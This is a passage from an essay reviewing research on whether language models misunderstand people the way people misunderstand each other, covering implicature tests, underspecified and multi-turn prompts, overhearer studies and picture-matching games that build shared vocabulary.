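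Some recent models make the opposite mistake and comply too readily. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) describes a test in which five coding models, including GPT-5.3 Codex, received a wrong diagnosis of a bug. When asked separately, the models mostly recognised that the diagnosis was wrong, but they still made more errors when they had it. This failure may not be unique to models, since the people in the 2023 experiment also followed misleading instructions. A junior programmer might well follow a senior colleague's bad diagnosis, but finding out how often would require giving programmers the same bugs.

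### Changes of wording that should not matter

To many users, AI mistakes seem more strange than frequent. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders defend this impression in their January 2025 essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, make several related mistakes together, and often realise when they don't know enough. According to Schneier and Sanders, a language model may be as likely to get calculus wrong as to say that cabbages eat goats, and it will state either error with the same confidence.

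The essay also makes an exception for sensitivity to wording, which helps the continuity view. A small change to a prompt can produce a very different response, but pollsters know that rephrasing a question can change people's answers too, so a model that reacts to a rephrased request may be doing nothing unusual.

An earlier study compared the two kinds of sensitivity. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) took questions from American opinion surveys and altered them in five ways known to affect people's answers. One was to replace a neutral question with "Wouldn't you agree that...?", which draws more agreement. They also scrambled or mistyped letters in three ways that, according to earlier research, don't change people's answers. They collected 50 answers to each question from each of nine models, variants of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

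No model shifted as people do on all five alterations, and every model shifted significantly in response to at least some of the typing errors. Training on people's preferences made the models less responsive to loaded wording and more responsive to typos. People are also easier to sway when they are unsure of their opinion, but the models did not show this pattern. So Schneier and Sanders are right that both people and models react to wording, but in 2023 the models reacted to different features of it than people do. The human data came from earlier research, and the result is weak evidence about whether a mistyped "odl files" would affect an agent in late 2026.

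In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with new human participants on moral dilemmas. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice even though the action stayed the same. GPT-4o was the exception, and people did not show the bias. It persisted in more realistic cases, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. A model with this bias might answer "no" when the manager asks whether to delete the contracts and "no" again when she asks whether to keep them.

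The cause of the bias is unclear. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a yes-or-no question ties together the verdict, the word that expresses it and its position among the printed options, so reversing the question changes all three. A run of "no" answers could therefore reflect a judgement about the case, a tendency to produce the word "no", or a tendency to choose whichever option is in a certain place. The last tendency would resemble human behaviour, because people filling in written surveys also favour options near the top of the list.

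### Hints and indirect requests

Users leave much of their intent unsaid, as when someone types "I don't know how to start this assignment" and expects help with it. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) asked people and models to sort prompts like this by what the writer wanted. Larger models agreed with people more closely than smaller ones. In another experiment, people rated responses as more relevant and better in quality when the researchers had prompted the model to attend to implied intent.

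Many tests of implied meaning have one right answer per item, which hides how far people differ. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) avoids this with a party game. A player sees a clue and a scale between two opposites, and guesses which point on the scale the clue stands for. With hot at 0, cold at 100 and the clue "early winter", the target was 70 and people's average guess was 76. The researchers collected 40 human guesses for each of 100 such problems.

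The strongest models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came close to human accuracy, and the guesses of the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. People's guesses were more spread out than the models', but this may not reflect a difference between human and machine readers, because the comparison sets 40 separate people against one model's range of answers. One person who played the same round 40 times would probably also vary less than 40 different people.

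Natural conversation is harder for models than a game. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognise a suggestion and then drop it when the speaker cancels it, as Grice's passer-by could have cancelled his suggestion about the petrol station. In one recorded conversation, a speaker mentions living close to a golf course, which suggests that the family plays there, then cancels that suggestion by adding that the house is taking up all their time.

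The strongest models matched people on suggestions that depend on a single word, such as "some" implying "not all", and on implied causes in newspaper text. But on real conversations, models struggled to do better than guessing. They were worse than people at dropping a suggestion after the speaker cancelled it, and even when the speaker denied the suggestion outright, strong models such as Qwen 3 32B Thinking were less accurate than people. Models also got many items right without seeing the remark that carried the suggestion, so they got some right by knowing what is usually true. People also rely on such knowledge, but it would not help when a speaker means something unusual.

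The most recent comparison is more favourable to models. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (November 2026, *PILAPS*) published a test in English and Mandarin Chinese that includes dialogue from two television comedies. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions as the models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Unstated point" covers remarks that suggest something by breaking one of Grice's expectations.

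| | Native speakers | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English humour | 66 | 78 | 42 |
| English irony | 85 | 95 | 54 |
| English unstated point | 79 | 87 | 53 |
| Chinese humour | 66.5 | 85 | 42 |
| Chinese irony | 90 | 95 | 52 |
| Chinese unstated point | 91 | 90 | 49 |

Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the native speakers on five of the six tasks, even though the researchers had switched off or minimised its built-in reasoning. Most of the other models fell well short. Part of Gemini's lead on humour could come from memorisation, since the right answer was always the original punchline and the script may have been in its training data. Cao and colleagues shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names to make this less likely, but they kept most of the dialogue unchanged.

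Scores also varied with where the models were developed. Averaged over the whole test, models from Chinese developers scored 67 percent in English and 71 percent in Chinese, while the others scored 66 percent in English and 56 percent in Chinese. The continuity view would predict something like this, because a listener with less exposure to a language is less able to fill in what a speaker leaves out. However, the comparison covers only four models in each group, and the groups differ in many ways besides their training languages.

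### Equal scores and different mistakes

Cao and colleagues also compared the kinds of mistakes people and models made. They labelled the wrong options by type, such as literal readings or implied meanings the speaker did not intend. On all six tasks in the table, literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's. For English irony, they accounted for 54 percent of the models' errors and 45 percent of people's. The gap was much wider for Chinese irony, at 76 percent against 15.

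The ten Chinese speakers made only about 20 errors on irony between them, so 15 percent is three answers. The figures for models combine all eight, and the weaker ones made most of the mistakes. Gemini-3.5-Flash made only three of the 219 errors on English irony. The analysis is decent evidence that weaker models lean towards literal meaning more than people do, but it provides almost no evidence about how the best model goes wrong.

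*VakyArth* (2026), a test in several Indian languages, found a similar pattern in four models. When they chose a wrong answer, it was the literal reading 59 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. All four models missed the same quarter of the inference items, and the same 42 percent of those that depended on social conventions. This overlap could mean that models share a weakness, or that those items are hard for anyone.

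Models can read too much into a question as well as take it too literally. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept a question the same and changed the situation around it. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model took it as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks the child to turn the volume down. People took this as a request for less noise, but a model took it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. Both misreadings gave far too much weight to a real detail, "confidently" in the first item and "sheepishly" in the second.

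On the 400 hardest items, people scored 88 percent on average, and the twelve models scored between 45 and 67 percent, with o3 highest. Arai and Ren's selection of items widened this gap. They kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, so the people who checked them could hardly average less than 80 percent. They also favoured items on which people had rejected the answer GPT-4o wrote when it generated the item, which puts any model that tends to answer like GPT-4o at a disadvantage. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82 percent.

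Still, these items come close to the hardest test for the continuity view, which is whether models agree with people where people agree with each other. Because of how the items were selected, they can't show how often models fail this test, but some models from 2025 did. A defender of the view could reply that on some items one person in five also chose a different answer, and nobody has checked whether those people chose the same harsh or overblown readings as the models.

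Added instructions also removed some of the difference. Arai and Ren prompted models to read charitably, to avoid conclusions the situation did not support, or to consider the question, the situation and the speaker's intent in turn. With these prompts, GPT-5-nano's score rose from 41 to 73 percent on the full set. A few lines of general advice cannot have taught it how siblings talk to each other, so it must already have had much of the knowledge it needed but not applied it. The larger models gained little or nothing from the prompts.

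## How much of the failure comes from the prompt and the channel

The people and models in those comparisons usually received everything they needed to answer. People who write prompts for real work often supply much less. The fair test would be to send the manager's line about old files to temporary workers who can't reply, and see whether they delete the contracts as often as AI agents do. The closest experiments test either models or people, but not both. Some measure how well models perform when a prompt leaves things out or arrives in pieces, and others measure how well people do when they can hear a conversation but not join it.

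### What a prompt leaves behind

When the manager speaks to her colleague at his desk, he gets a good deal besides her words.

| What the colleague has | What it could tell him | What remains in a one-line prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Shared history | On Tuesday she complained about duplicate drafts | Nothing, unless the agent keeps notes or can search her mail |
| Tone of voice | She sounds worried about the full drive | Whatever she can put into typed words |
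| Gesture | She points at one subfolder | Nothing, so she has to name it |
| A shared view of the task | They both see the contracts on his screen | The agent can list the files, but she doesn't see the list |
| The chance to interrupt | She says "not those" as he selects the contracts | A stop button, if she happens to be watching |

The chance to interrupt may matter most, because people use it to make up for the other losses. In an exchange that Clark and Brennan analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers that they don't. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan has uttered his question but has not managed to ask it until Barbara shows that she has understood. Speakers can also watch for signs of misunderstanding while they are still talking. Clark and Krych (2004) complain that most accounts of language ignore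 this and treat speaking as something a person does alone. That description does fit someone typing a prompt, at least until the agent starts work.

With only a note on the desk, the temporary worker would also lack nearly everything in the table. This supports the continuity view only if people and models cope equally well with what is left.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. They chose three jobs that companies give to models: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. For each job they drew up 20 requirements from real prompts, a model's guesses about what could go wrong and its analysis of faulty outputs. They kept only requirements that at least one of three human annotators thought important. The researchers then wrote prompts that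 each stated ten of the 20, rotating the ten so that every requirement appeared equally often. A script or a language model checked the outputs against the whole list.

In one example, a traveller asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. The developer has instructed the model in the prompt to be friendly and not to handle bookings, but hasn't mentioned visas or the weather.

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met it by an average of 22.6 percent. Yet in 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7 percent. It was 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about bad weather.

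The models thus tended to supply what almost everyone wants and miss what matters only occasionally. A travel agent would probably bring up the visa, but Yang and colleagues did not give any travel agents the same prompts, so there is no human figure to compare with the 22.6 percent. People would surely have missed some of the requirements too, since an item could make the list even if two of the three annotators did not think it important. This limited result fits the continuity view, because the writer leaves something out and the reader fills the gap with whatever is usual.

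The models' inconsistency is harder to explain this way. Whether they met an unstated requirement depended on which other requirements the prompt stated, and their scores on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much between prompts as their scores on stated ones. Updates also changed their behavior. GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48 percent less likely than its May version to write text that a reader could skim. Employees seldom change that much in three months, although a firm may notice a similar change when it replaces one.

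Grice's account suggests a more ordinary reason for the variation between prompts. When someone writes out ten instructions, a reader may assume she has covered what matters and take her silence about visas as a sign that she doesn't want them mentioned. Ten different instructions would give a different impression. Human readers might respond inconsistently for the same reason, but testing this would require giving them the same prompts.

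Writing every requirement down only partly solves the problem. The models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when the prompt contained only that one. When the prompt listed 19, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. Some of the requirements conflicted, but many of those met less often had no obvious conflict with the others. A person given 19 instructions would forget a few too, but again there is no figure for how many.

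### One request in several messages

Users often start with a vague request and add details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects models by splitting each of 600 instructions from standard tests into pieces. In one of them, a maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get three hours instead of the correct five.

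GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or when the pieces ran out. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, running every instruction ten times in each condition.

Models performed 39 percent worse on average in the split conversations than with the original instructions. With the list, they kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had not lost much information. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers.

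| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

The models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then keep relying on that answer. GPT-4o averaged 90.9 percent on these tasks when it received the list in a fresh conversation, but only 76.6 percent when the list came at the end of a split conversation, even though the last message contained everything it needed. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, did about as badly as the rest, possibly because their replies were a third longer and longer replies contained more assumptions.

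Laban and colleagues also tried to separate lost ability from lost reliability, using the spread of scores over the ten runs of each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16 percent in the split conversations, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. A model's good and bad runs on a typical instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly became less reliable and lost little ability.

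That conclusion needs care because, on tasks with only right and wrong answers, aptitude can stay the same even when a model fails much more often. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction, but in only three of ten when the pieces arrive separately. Its aptitude is 100 both times, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The aptitude scores do show that the models could still sometimes reach the right answer in a conversation.

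This is the best evidence so far that a model can fail because of how information arrives, even when it could handle the information itself. It does not establish the difference view, though, because no people did the tasks. Most people would presumably change "three hours" to "five" on learning that the snowballs melt. It is less clear how well they would handle a database query that arrived in six instalments, especially if they had to propose an answer after each one.

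The simulated user also behaved oddly when a model gave a wrong answer, supplying the next piece without objecting. People who move on in a conversation have usually accepted what the other person just said, so a human listener might also have wrongly concluded that the user accepted the answer.

### Repetitions on newer models

Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the failure to this kind of misunderstanding in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). In February 2026 they repeated the experiment on the four right-or-wrong tasks, with the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 91 to 48.5 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's fell from 94.7 to 60.8 percent.

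Next they had a second model rewrite each conversation as one complete request. They gave it a few rules that another model had worked out by comparing failed conversations with prompts that had succeeded. One rule was that a user who has not explicitly approved the last answer is not satisfied with it. The rewriting raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6 percent and DeepSeek's to 81.9. A memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation barely helped GPT-4o-mini, the only model they tried it on, which suggests that forgetting was not the main problem.

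The rule about approval supports the continuity view rather well, because it describes a peculiarity of this speaker that anyone who worked for her would have to learn.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap. Their argument rests on equivocation, here the uncertainty about the user's intent that remains after the conversation. If the user leaves something out, even a more capable model can't recover it. That is true after the first message. But by the last message the user has supplied every piece, and the model that rewrites the request works from the same transcript plus some general advice, so the transcript must contain most of what it needs.

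*Found in Conversation* (May 2026) is also evidence against their argument. Models whose performance fell by at least 31 percent when instructions arrived in pieces recovered between 75 and 100 percent of the loss after a form of self-training, though the smallest model then did worse on complete instructions. If training can remove most of the loss, the channel did carry the information, and the models could acquire whatever they lacked. This makes it harder to explain these failures by something a language model can never have.

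The loss also varies a good deal between models. In September 2026, Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models on factual questions that require evidence from several documents, which a search program was used to find. Accuracy fell by 11.7 percent on average when the question arrived in pieces. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, which scored highest, lost 5.4 points, while Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, although its answers varied nearly twice as much from run to run. Across all ten models, unreliability rose by 47 percent and aptitude fell by 1.9 points. These losses are smaller than those from 2025, but the tasks are different and the scoring counts the best answer in each conversation, so the figures don't show that models have improved.

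Part of this loss happened before any model misread anything. Splitting a question turns its details into chatty clues, such as a remark that a show's creator is "whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", and some search programs then fetched the wrong documents. This part of the loss comes from the channel and would also affect a person who relied on the same search program. But even when the search found every necessary document for both the whole and the split question, the models scored 11.6 points lower on the split version because they failed to put the evidence together.

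Laban and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Handa and Azad did not have people do the tasks. They compared each model's performance in conversation with its own performance when given a complete prompt, and showed that many models do worse in conversation.

### Hearing every word without taking part

The nearest human parallel comes from research on overhearers. In a 1989 study by the psychologists Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, one person described picture cards so that a partner could put an identical set in the same order. Each pair repeated the task over several rounds, while other people heard every word but could not speak.

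*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the partners matched the cards almost perfectly. The overhearers got about 80 percent right in the first round and about 90 percent by the fourth. Those who started listening only in the third round got 68 to 73 percent right, even when they could pause the recording.

These listeners heard the same words as the partners and presumably had much the same minds. The partners kept talking about a card until both were satisfied, but an overhearer who was still puzzled had no way to delay them. This is the continuity view's best evidence about the channel, because it shows that people also understand less when they can't take part.

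Clark and Murphy (1982) argue in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* that speakers design each remark for particular listeners, who rely on that design to interpret it. Speakers don't design remarks for eavesdroppers, but the manager addresses her prompt to the agent and can try to word it accordingly. The agent is more like an eavesdropper when she forwards a long email thread and tells it to do what everyone agreed, because the people in the thread were writing for each other.

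Wang and colleagues put models in roughly this position. They used transcripts from 2001 in which ten pairs of students matched pictures of dogs and baskets, four rounds of each, without error. Seven models that can interpret images read the transcripts and tried to pick out the same ten pictures, in order, from a set of 13. The highest average accuracy in any round was 76.5 percent, by Gemini-2.0-Flash on baskets. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did somewhat worse, and the models with openly available weights never got above 43 percent.

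All of these scores are below the 80 to 90 percent of the 1989 overhearers, but Wang and colleagues did not test any human overhearers. The 1989 overhearers listened to different pairs talking about different pictures. They also heard the speakers' voices, whereas the models got a transcript that they could consult as often as they needed. The comparison suggests that the models did worse, but it doesn't show by how much.

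Wang and colleagues also report that the models, unlike human overhearers, did not improve as they followed the same pair over several rounds, but their figures are less clear-cut. On pictures of dogs, Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o gained about 3.5 points per round when they started from the first round, close to the pace of the 1989 overhearers. But improvement was inconsistent. The same two models gained less on baskets, their gains from later starting points were mostly too uncertain to count as improvement, and some of the smaller models got worse.

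The follow-up tests give more support to the difference view. Telling GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-VL-32B the right answers after each round made no significant difference, though we would expect a person to benefit from seeing which dog the pair had meant. Giving GPT-4o all four transcripts at once lowered its accuracy on the last round of baskets by 26 points. The extra information hurt its performance, much as a long conversation did in the experiments with split instructions.

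GPT-4o did 16 points better on dogs when it received one description at a time. Much of its trouble therefore seems to have come from keeping track of ten descriptions and 13 pictures, rather than from understanding what people say about a dog. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

### How people treat an artificial partner

People may not talk to a machine as they would to a colleague. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, found that people tried less often to repair misunderstandings when they read a chatbot's replies on a screen instead of hearing a person speak them, and when they knew that a machine had produced the words. The chatbot was Cleverbot, which predates today's language models.

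The effect of the screen is hard to interpret, because people may let more misunderstandings pass in writing whoever they are talking to. The effect of knowing that they were talking to a chatbot is easier to interpret, because the chatbot was equally capable whether or not people knew.

The finding fits the continuity view because it attributes part of the failure to the speaker. A defender of the difference view can accept it and point out that a colleague would have received the correction. Prompting an agent then does differ from asking a person, but the difference is in how people behave and isn't evidence that the agent lacks anything.

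The result may not hold in 2026. Cleverbot could do little with a correction, so people may have been sensible to give up on it. People who have seen an agent fix its work after a complaint have more reason to complain again. But if users still let errors pass, the simulated user who never objected was more realistic than it seemed.

Beliefs about a hearer can also make people take more care. People give longer and more detailed directions to a stranger who seems to be from out of town, and they stick more closely to a computer's wording when they believe the computer is less capable. A manager who thinks her AI agent is not very capable may therefore write it a better prompt than she would write for a colleague. If its fluent replies have convinced her that it is clever, she may send it the same short message she would send a colleague, and then correct it less than she would correct the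 colleague.

An experiment could measure the manager's share of the failure by having a person secretly answer every message. Half the managers would believe they were writing to a colleague, and half to an AI agent. If the second group lost more contracts, the recipient could not explain the difference.

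## Whether people and models can build shared meaning in conversation

Colleagues who keep working together develop a private vocabulary. Suppose the manager once complained about "that subfolder of half-finished rebrand stuff that nobody wants to open", and her colleague said "oh, the swamp". A month later she can write "clear out the swamp" and he will know which files she means. If an agent can't build up this kind of vocabulary with her, a misunderstanding that she and her colleague would settle once may recur with every prompt.

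### Names for things that have none

Psychologists study this with the reference game, the kind of picture-matching task that Schober and Clark's overhearers listened to. One partner, the director, describes the same pictures over several rounds so that the other, the matcher, can pick them out. The pictures are often tangrams, figures made from a few simple shapes, because these have no agreed names and the partners have to invent some.

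Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, review classic studies of how people agree on descriptions. In the 1960s Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had people describe unfamiliar designs to each other, and the descriptions grew shorter as the conversation went on. Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs showed in 1986 that the listener contributes by questioning or accepting a description. In 1996 Susan Brennan and Clark used the term "conceptual pact" for the temporary agreement two partners reach on how to describe a thing. People may keep to a pact even when a more efficient description is available.

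In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people had to match pictures of baskets over a typed chat. (An LVLM is a large language model that also takes in pictures.) The pair tried several descriptions of one basket in the first two rounds and settled on "scary rodent" by the third, with the matcher supplying some of the words. Their agreement was a pact rather than a convention, which a whole community shares. Any English speaker knows what a rodent is, but "scary rodent" picks out that basket only for those two people.

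### Mixed pairs do worst

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (February 2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared pairs of people, pairs of AI players and mixed pairs. The AI players were GPT-5 as it was in October 2025, set to low reasoning effort. Each pair went through ten tangrams five times. One partner described the target picture, and the other, the matcher, chose a picture but could not reply. Both partners then saw the target and the matcher's choice, and they swapped roles after every picture. The 109 human players were not told whether their partner was a person.

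| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | A person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first time through | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy by the end | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description, first time through | 20 | 58 | in between |
| Words per description, by the end | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Descriptions that mainly compare the figure to something | 68% | 5% | 24% |

The two copies of GPT-5 started badly and finished almost perfect, but without forming pacts as people do. People said things like "the ice skater", whereas GPT-5 listed shapes and positions at nearly the same length every time. After the first round, the copy playing matcher may not have needed to interpret these lists, because its input included the earlier descriptions and results. It could look for wording it had seen before and choose the picture that had gone with it.

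When a person was paired with GPT-5, the person often proposed a short name for a figure and GPT-5 did not adopt it. Directors generally stayed closer to their last description of a figure if it had worked, but GPT-5 showed no reliable sign of doing this when its matcher was a person.

A difference in style might explain all this, so Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told GPT-5 to compare figures to things, keep descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. For example, a description might begin as "leaping dancer" with some detail about the arms and legs, then lose the detail in later rounds. Mixed pairs then used about as few words as human pairs, and their accuracy rose a little. GPT-5 also began to stick with descriptions that had worked, and its partners took it for a person 59 percent of the time. But mixed pairs were still clearly less accurate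 than human pairs and reused fewer of each other's words.

Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need shared interpretive biases, meaning similar ways of interpreting a figure before anyone has described it. Two people may both interpret a figure as a dancer, while GPT-5 interprets it as a diamond on two triangles. The accountant and the programmer also had different priors, but about files instead of shapes. On this explanation, the ability to form a pact belongs to the pair rather than to either partner, and GPT-5 would need only a partner with similar biases.

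The experiment can't show that the gap is between people and machines, because the three kinds of pair also differ in how alike the partners are. Two copies of one model are more alike than any two people. The human pairs were fairly alike too, since all the players were undergraduates at one university. Nobody in the study played with a person from a very different background, so the results don't show whether 70 percent is unusually low for partners who differ that much. The researchers also revised their humanlike prompt by watching GPT-5 play against itself. A prompt revised by watching it play with people might have done better.

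### Another game, and the opposite result for AI pairs

Zeng and colleagues had reported a month earlier that AI pairs became less accurate over repeated rounds of a matching task. In each of four rounds, a director described 12 baskets in order, one by one, and a matcher had to arrange the same baskets in that order, picking them out from a set with a few extras. Only the human pairs improved significantly, from 80 percent accuracy to over 90. Pairs of GPT-5.2 fell from 92.2 percent to 90.1, 84.4 and finally 76.6. When GPT-5.2 directed and a person matched, accuracy started at 85 percent and fell by about 15 points a round. When a person directed and GPT-5.2 matched, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and stayed roughly flat.

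*TRACE* (2026) also cites Zhao and Conwell (2025), who tested five models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on tangrams. Human pairs improved from 78 to 96 percent over six rounds, but the AI pairs showed nothing comparable.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
| Reasoning effort | Low | None |
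| Task | Pick one tangram at a time | Put 12 baskets in order |
| Roles | Swap after every picture | Stay the same |
| Talk | One description, no reply | Free chat |
| Feedback | After every picture | After every round |
| Accuracy of AI pairs | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% |

Swapping roles lets each partner use the other's words, which might help a pair converge. But people improved in Zeng and colleagues' game without swapping, so people, at least, don't need it. Feedback after every picture probably explains much of the rise in the other game, because the matcher learns exactly what each description stood for. The GPT-5 pairs made their biggest gain, 30 points, right after their first time through the figures. But it is harder to see how less frequent feedback would make a pair that starts at 92 percent get worse.

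The transcripts suggest that GPT-5.2 lost track of which baskets had been placed and which came next. In later rounds it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described one that wasn't the target. In one game it told a human matcher to place a basket shaped like a cat's head when the next one in order was a rounded bucket. In the following round it described a basket that was already in place. The matcher typed "that was already placed", and GPT-5.2 replied that this was correct. The matcher had understood every word, so no amount of shared meaning would have helped. These ordering errors can't occur in a game that shows one picture at a time.

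Reasoning effort may be the main reason for the conflict. Zeng and colleagues had turned it off so that GPT-5.2 would answer at the pace of a conversation. In follow-up games between two copies of GPT-5.2, they turned it on:

| Reasoning effort | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92 | 90 | 84 | 77 |
| Low | 100 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| Medium | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
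| High | 92 | 92 | 83 | 100 |

They saw no evidence of common ground here because accuracy did not rise steadily. But a pair that starts at 92 or 100 percent has almost no room to improve, and accuracy no longer falls to 77 percent. These figures are suggestive at best, since each comes from only one or two games in which a single basket accounts for about eight percentage points. The other half of the finding is unaffected, because even with reasoning on, the pairs used more than a thousand words a round and showed no steady tendency to use fewer.

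The instructions may also have done some harm. Before each round, the prompt described feedback from earlier rounds as showing "DIFFERENT baskets", although the same 12 were used each time in a new order. A model that took this literally had a reason not to rely on what it had learned. Accuracy also fell, from 100 to 75 percent, with a simpler prompt that left out the advice on how to communicate, but Zeng and colleagues don't mention removing the line about different baskets.

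Another of their follow-ups, which paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.5, bears on the idea of shared biases. The pairs with Gemini ended at 50 percent. The pairs with Claude ended at 8 percent when GPT-5.2 directed and 63 percent when Claude did. There were too few games for the exact numbers to mean much, but two different models did worse together than two copies of the same model. If that holds up, mixed pairs have trouble because the partners differ, and two models can differ too.

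*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, June 2026) seems at first to rule out low reasoning effort as the explanation. It reports on 45 pairs of GPT-5 players at high reasoning effort, who swapped roles after each success and were told about wrong guesses. The odds of success still fell to about a third of their previous value with each increase of one standard deviation in the round number.

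Their counts suggest that this decline is an artefact of how games ended. There were 45 unsuccessful rounds in 45 games. A wrong guess did not end a round, which went on until the matcher found the target, but a game ended as soon as a director revealed the two-letter tag that stood in for clicking on a shape. The unsuccessful rounds are probably the ones that ended each game, which would put them last however well the pair had been doing.

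### Whether the shared words belong to the pair

High scores for reusing words can mislead, partly because researchers calculate them differently. Let A be the set of words in a pair's last description of a figure and B the set in the new one. Jones and colleagues divide the shared words by all the words in either description, while Zeng and colleagues divide by the length of the new description and count only content words:

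Jones and colleagues: |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Zeng and colleagues: |A ∩ B| / |B|

Suppose a pair shortens "leaping dancer, raised arm" to "leaping dancer". The first measure gives 2/4, or 0.5, and the second gives 2/2, or 1. A pair that repeats a 58-word description unchanged gets 1 on both. Two copies of GPT-5 ended with about twice the overlap of human pairs on the first measure, but they could have scored this high without ever making a pact.

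Wang and colleagues designed a better test, reasoning that if a pair's shared words come from their history together, those words should disappear without that history. They created artificial pairs by matching a round from one real pair with a round from another, where both were describing the same target at about the same point in the game. They then checked whether the two sets of players used the same words. The human data came from 42 recorded conversations about a board of 20 coloured tangram pieces.

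In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained a word or phrase that the partners shared. This hardly ever happened in the artificial human pairs, because one pair's label, such as "the batman", meant nothing to another pair. For GPT-5, the share was 98 percent in both real and artificial pairs. A typical description was "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", which any copy of GPT-5 might have written for any other.

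This is good evidence that GPT-5's shared wording did not depend on who its partner was, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 can't form a pact. Its turns were about 59 words long, compared with 7 for people, and two descriptions of that length will nearly always have something in common, so real pairs had no room to score higher than artificial ones. Its games were also short, with a given piece mentioned 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for human pairs, so GPT-5 had few chances to reuse a name. Two copies of the same model also have little use for a private name, since they would describe the piece the same way without one. The manager would want to know whether GPT-5 picks up "the swamp" from a person, but none of GPT-5's games included a person.

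Poelitz and colleagues did put people in the game, pairing 40 participants with the older GPT-4.1. In each puzzle, one partner could see a target pattern and the other had to build it from 24 pieces. The same pieces appeared in every puzzle, but the pairs did not get more accurate. The only convergence was that people adopted the model's terms. GPT-4.1 used identification numbers when it moved pieces, and people started writing things like "put ID0 on 0,0", even though they then had to remember which number went with which piece.

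### Repair, and trouble with seeing

In one of those games, a person told GPT-4.1 to turn a striped piece by 90 degrees. In a later puzzle, the model placed the piece as it had before the correction, and the person had to give the same correction again. Having to repeat a correction is a nuisance between colleagues, but how often a pair recovers from a misunderstanding at all matters more.

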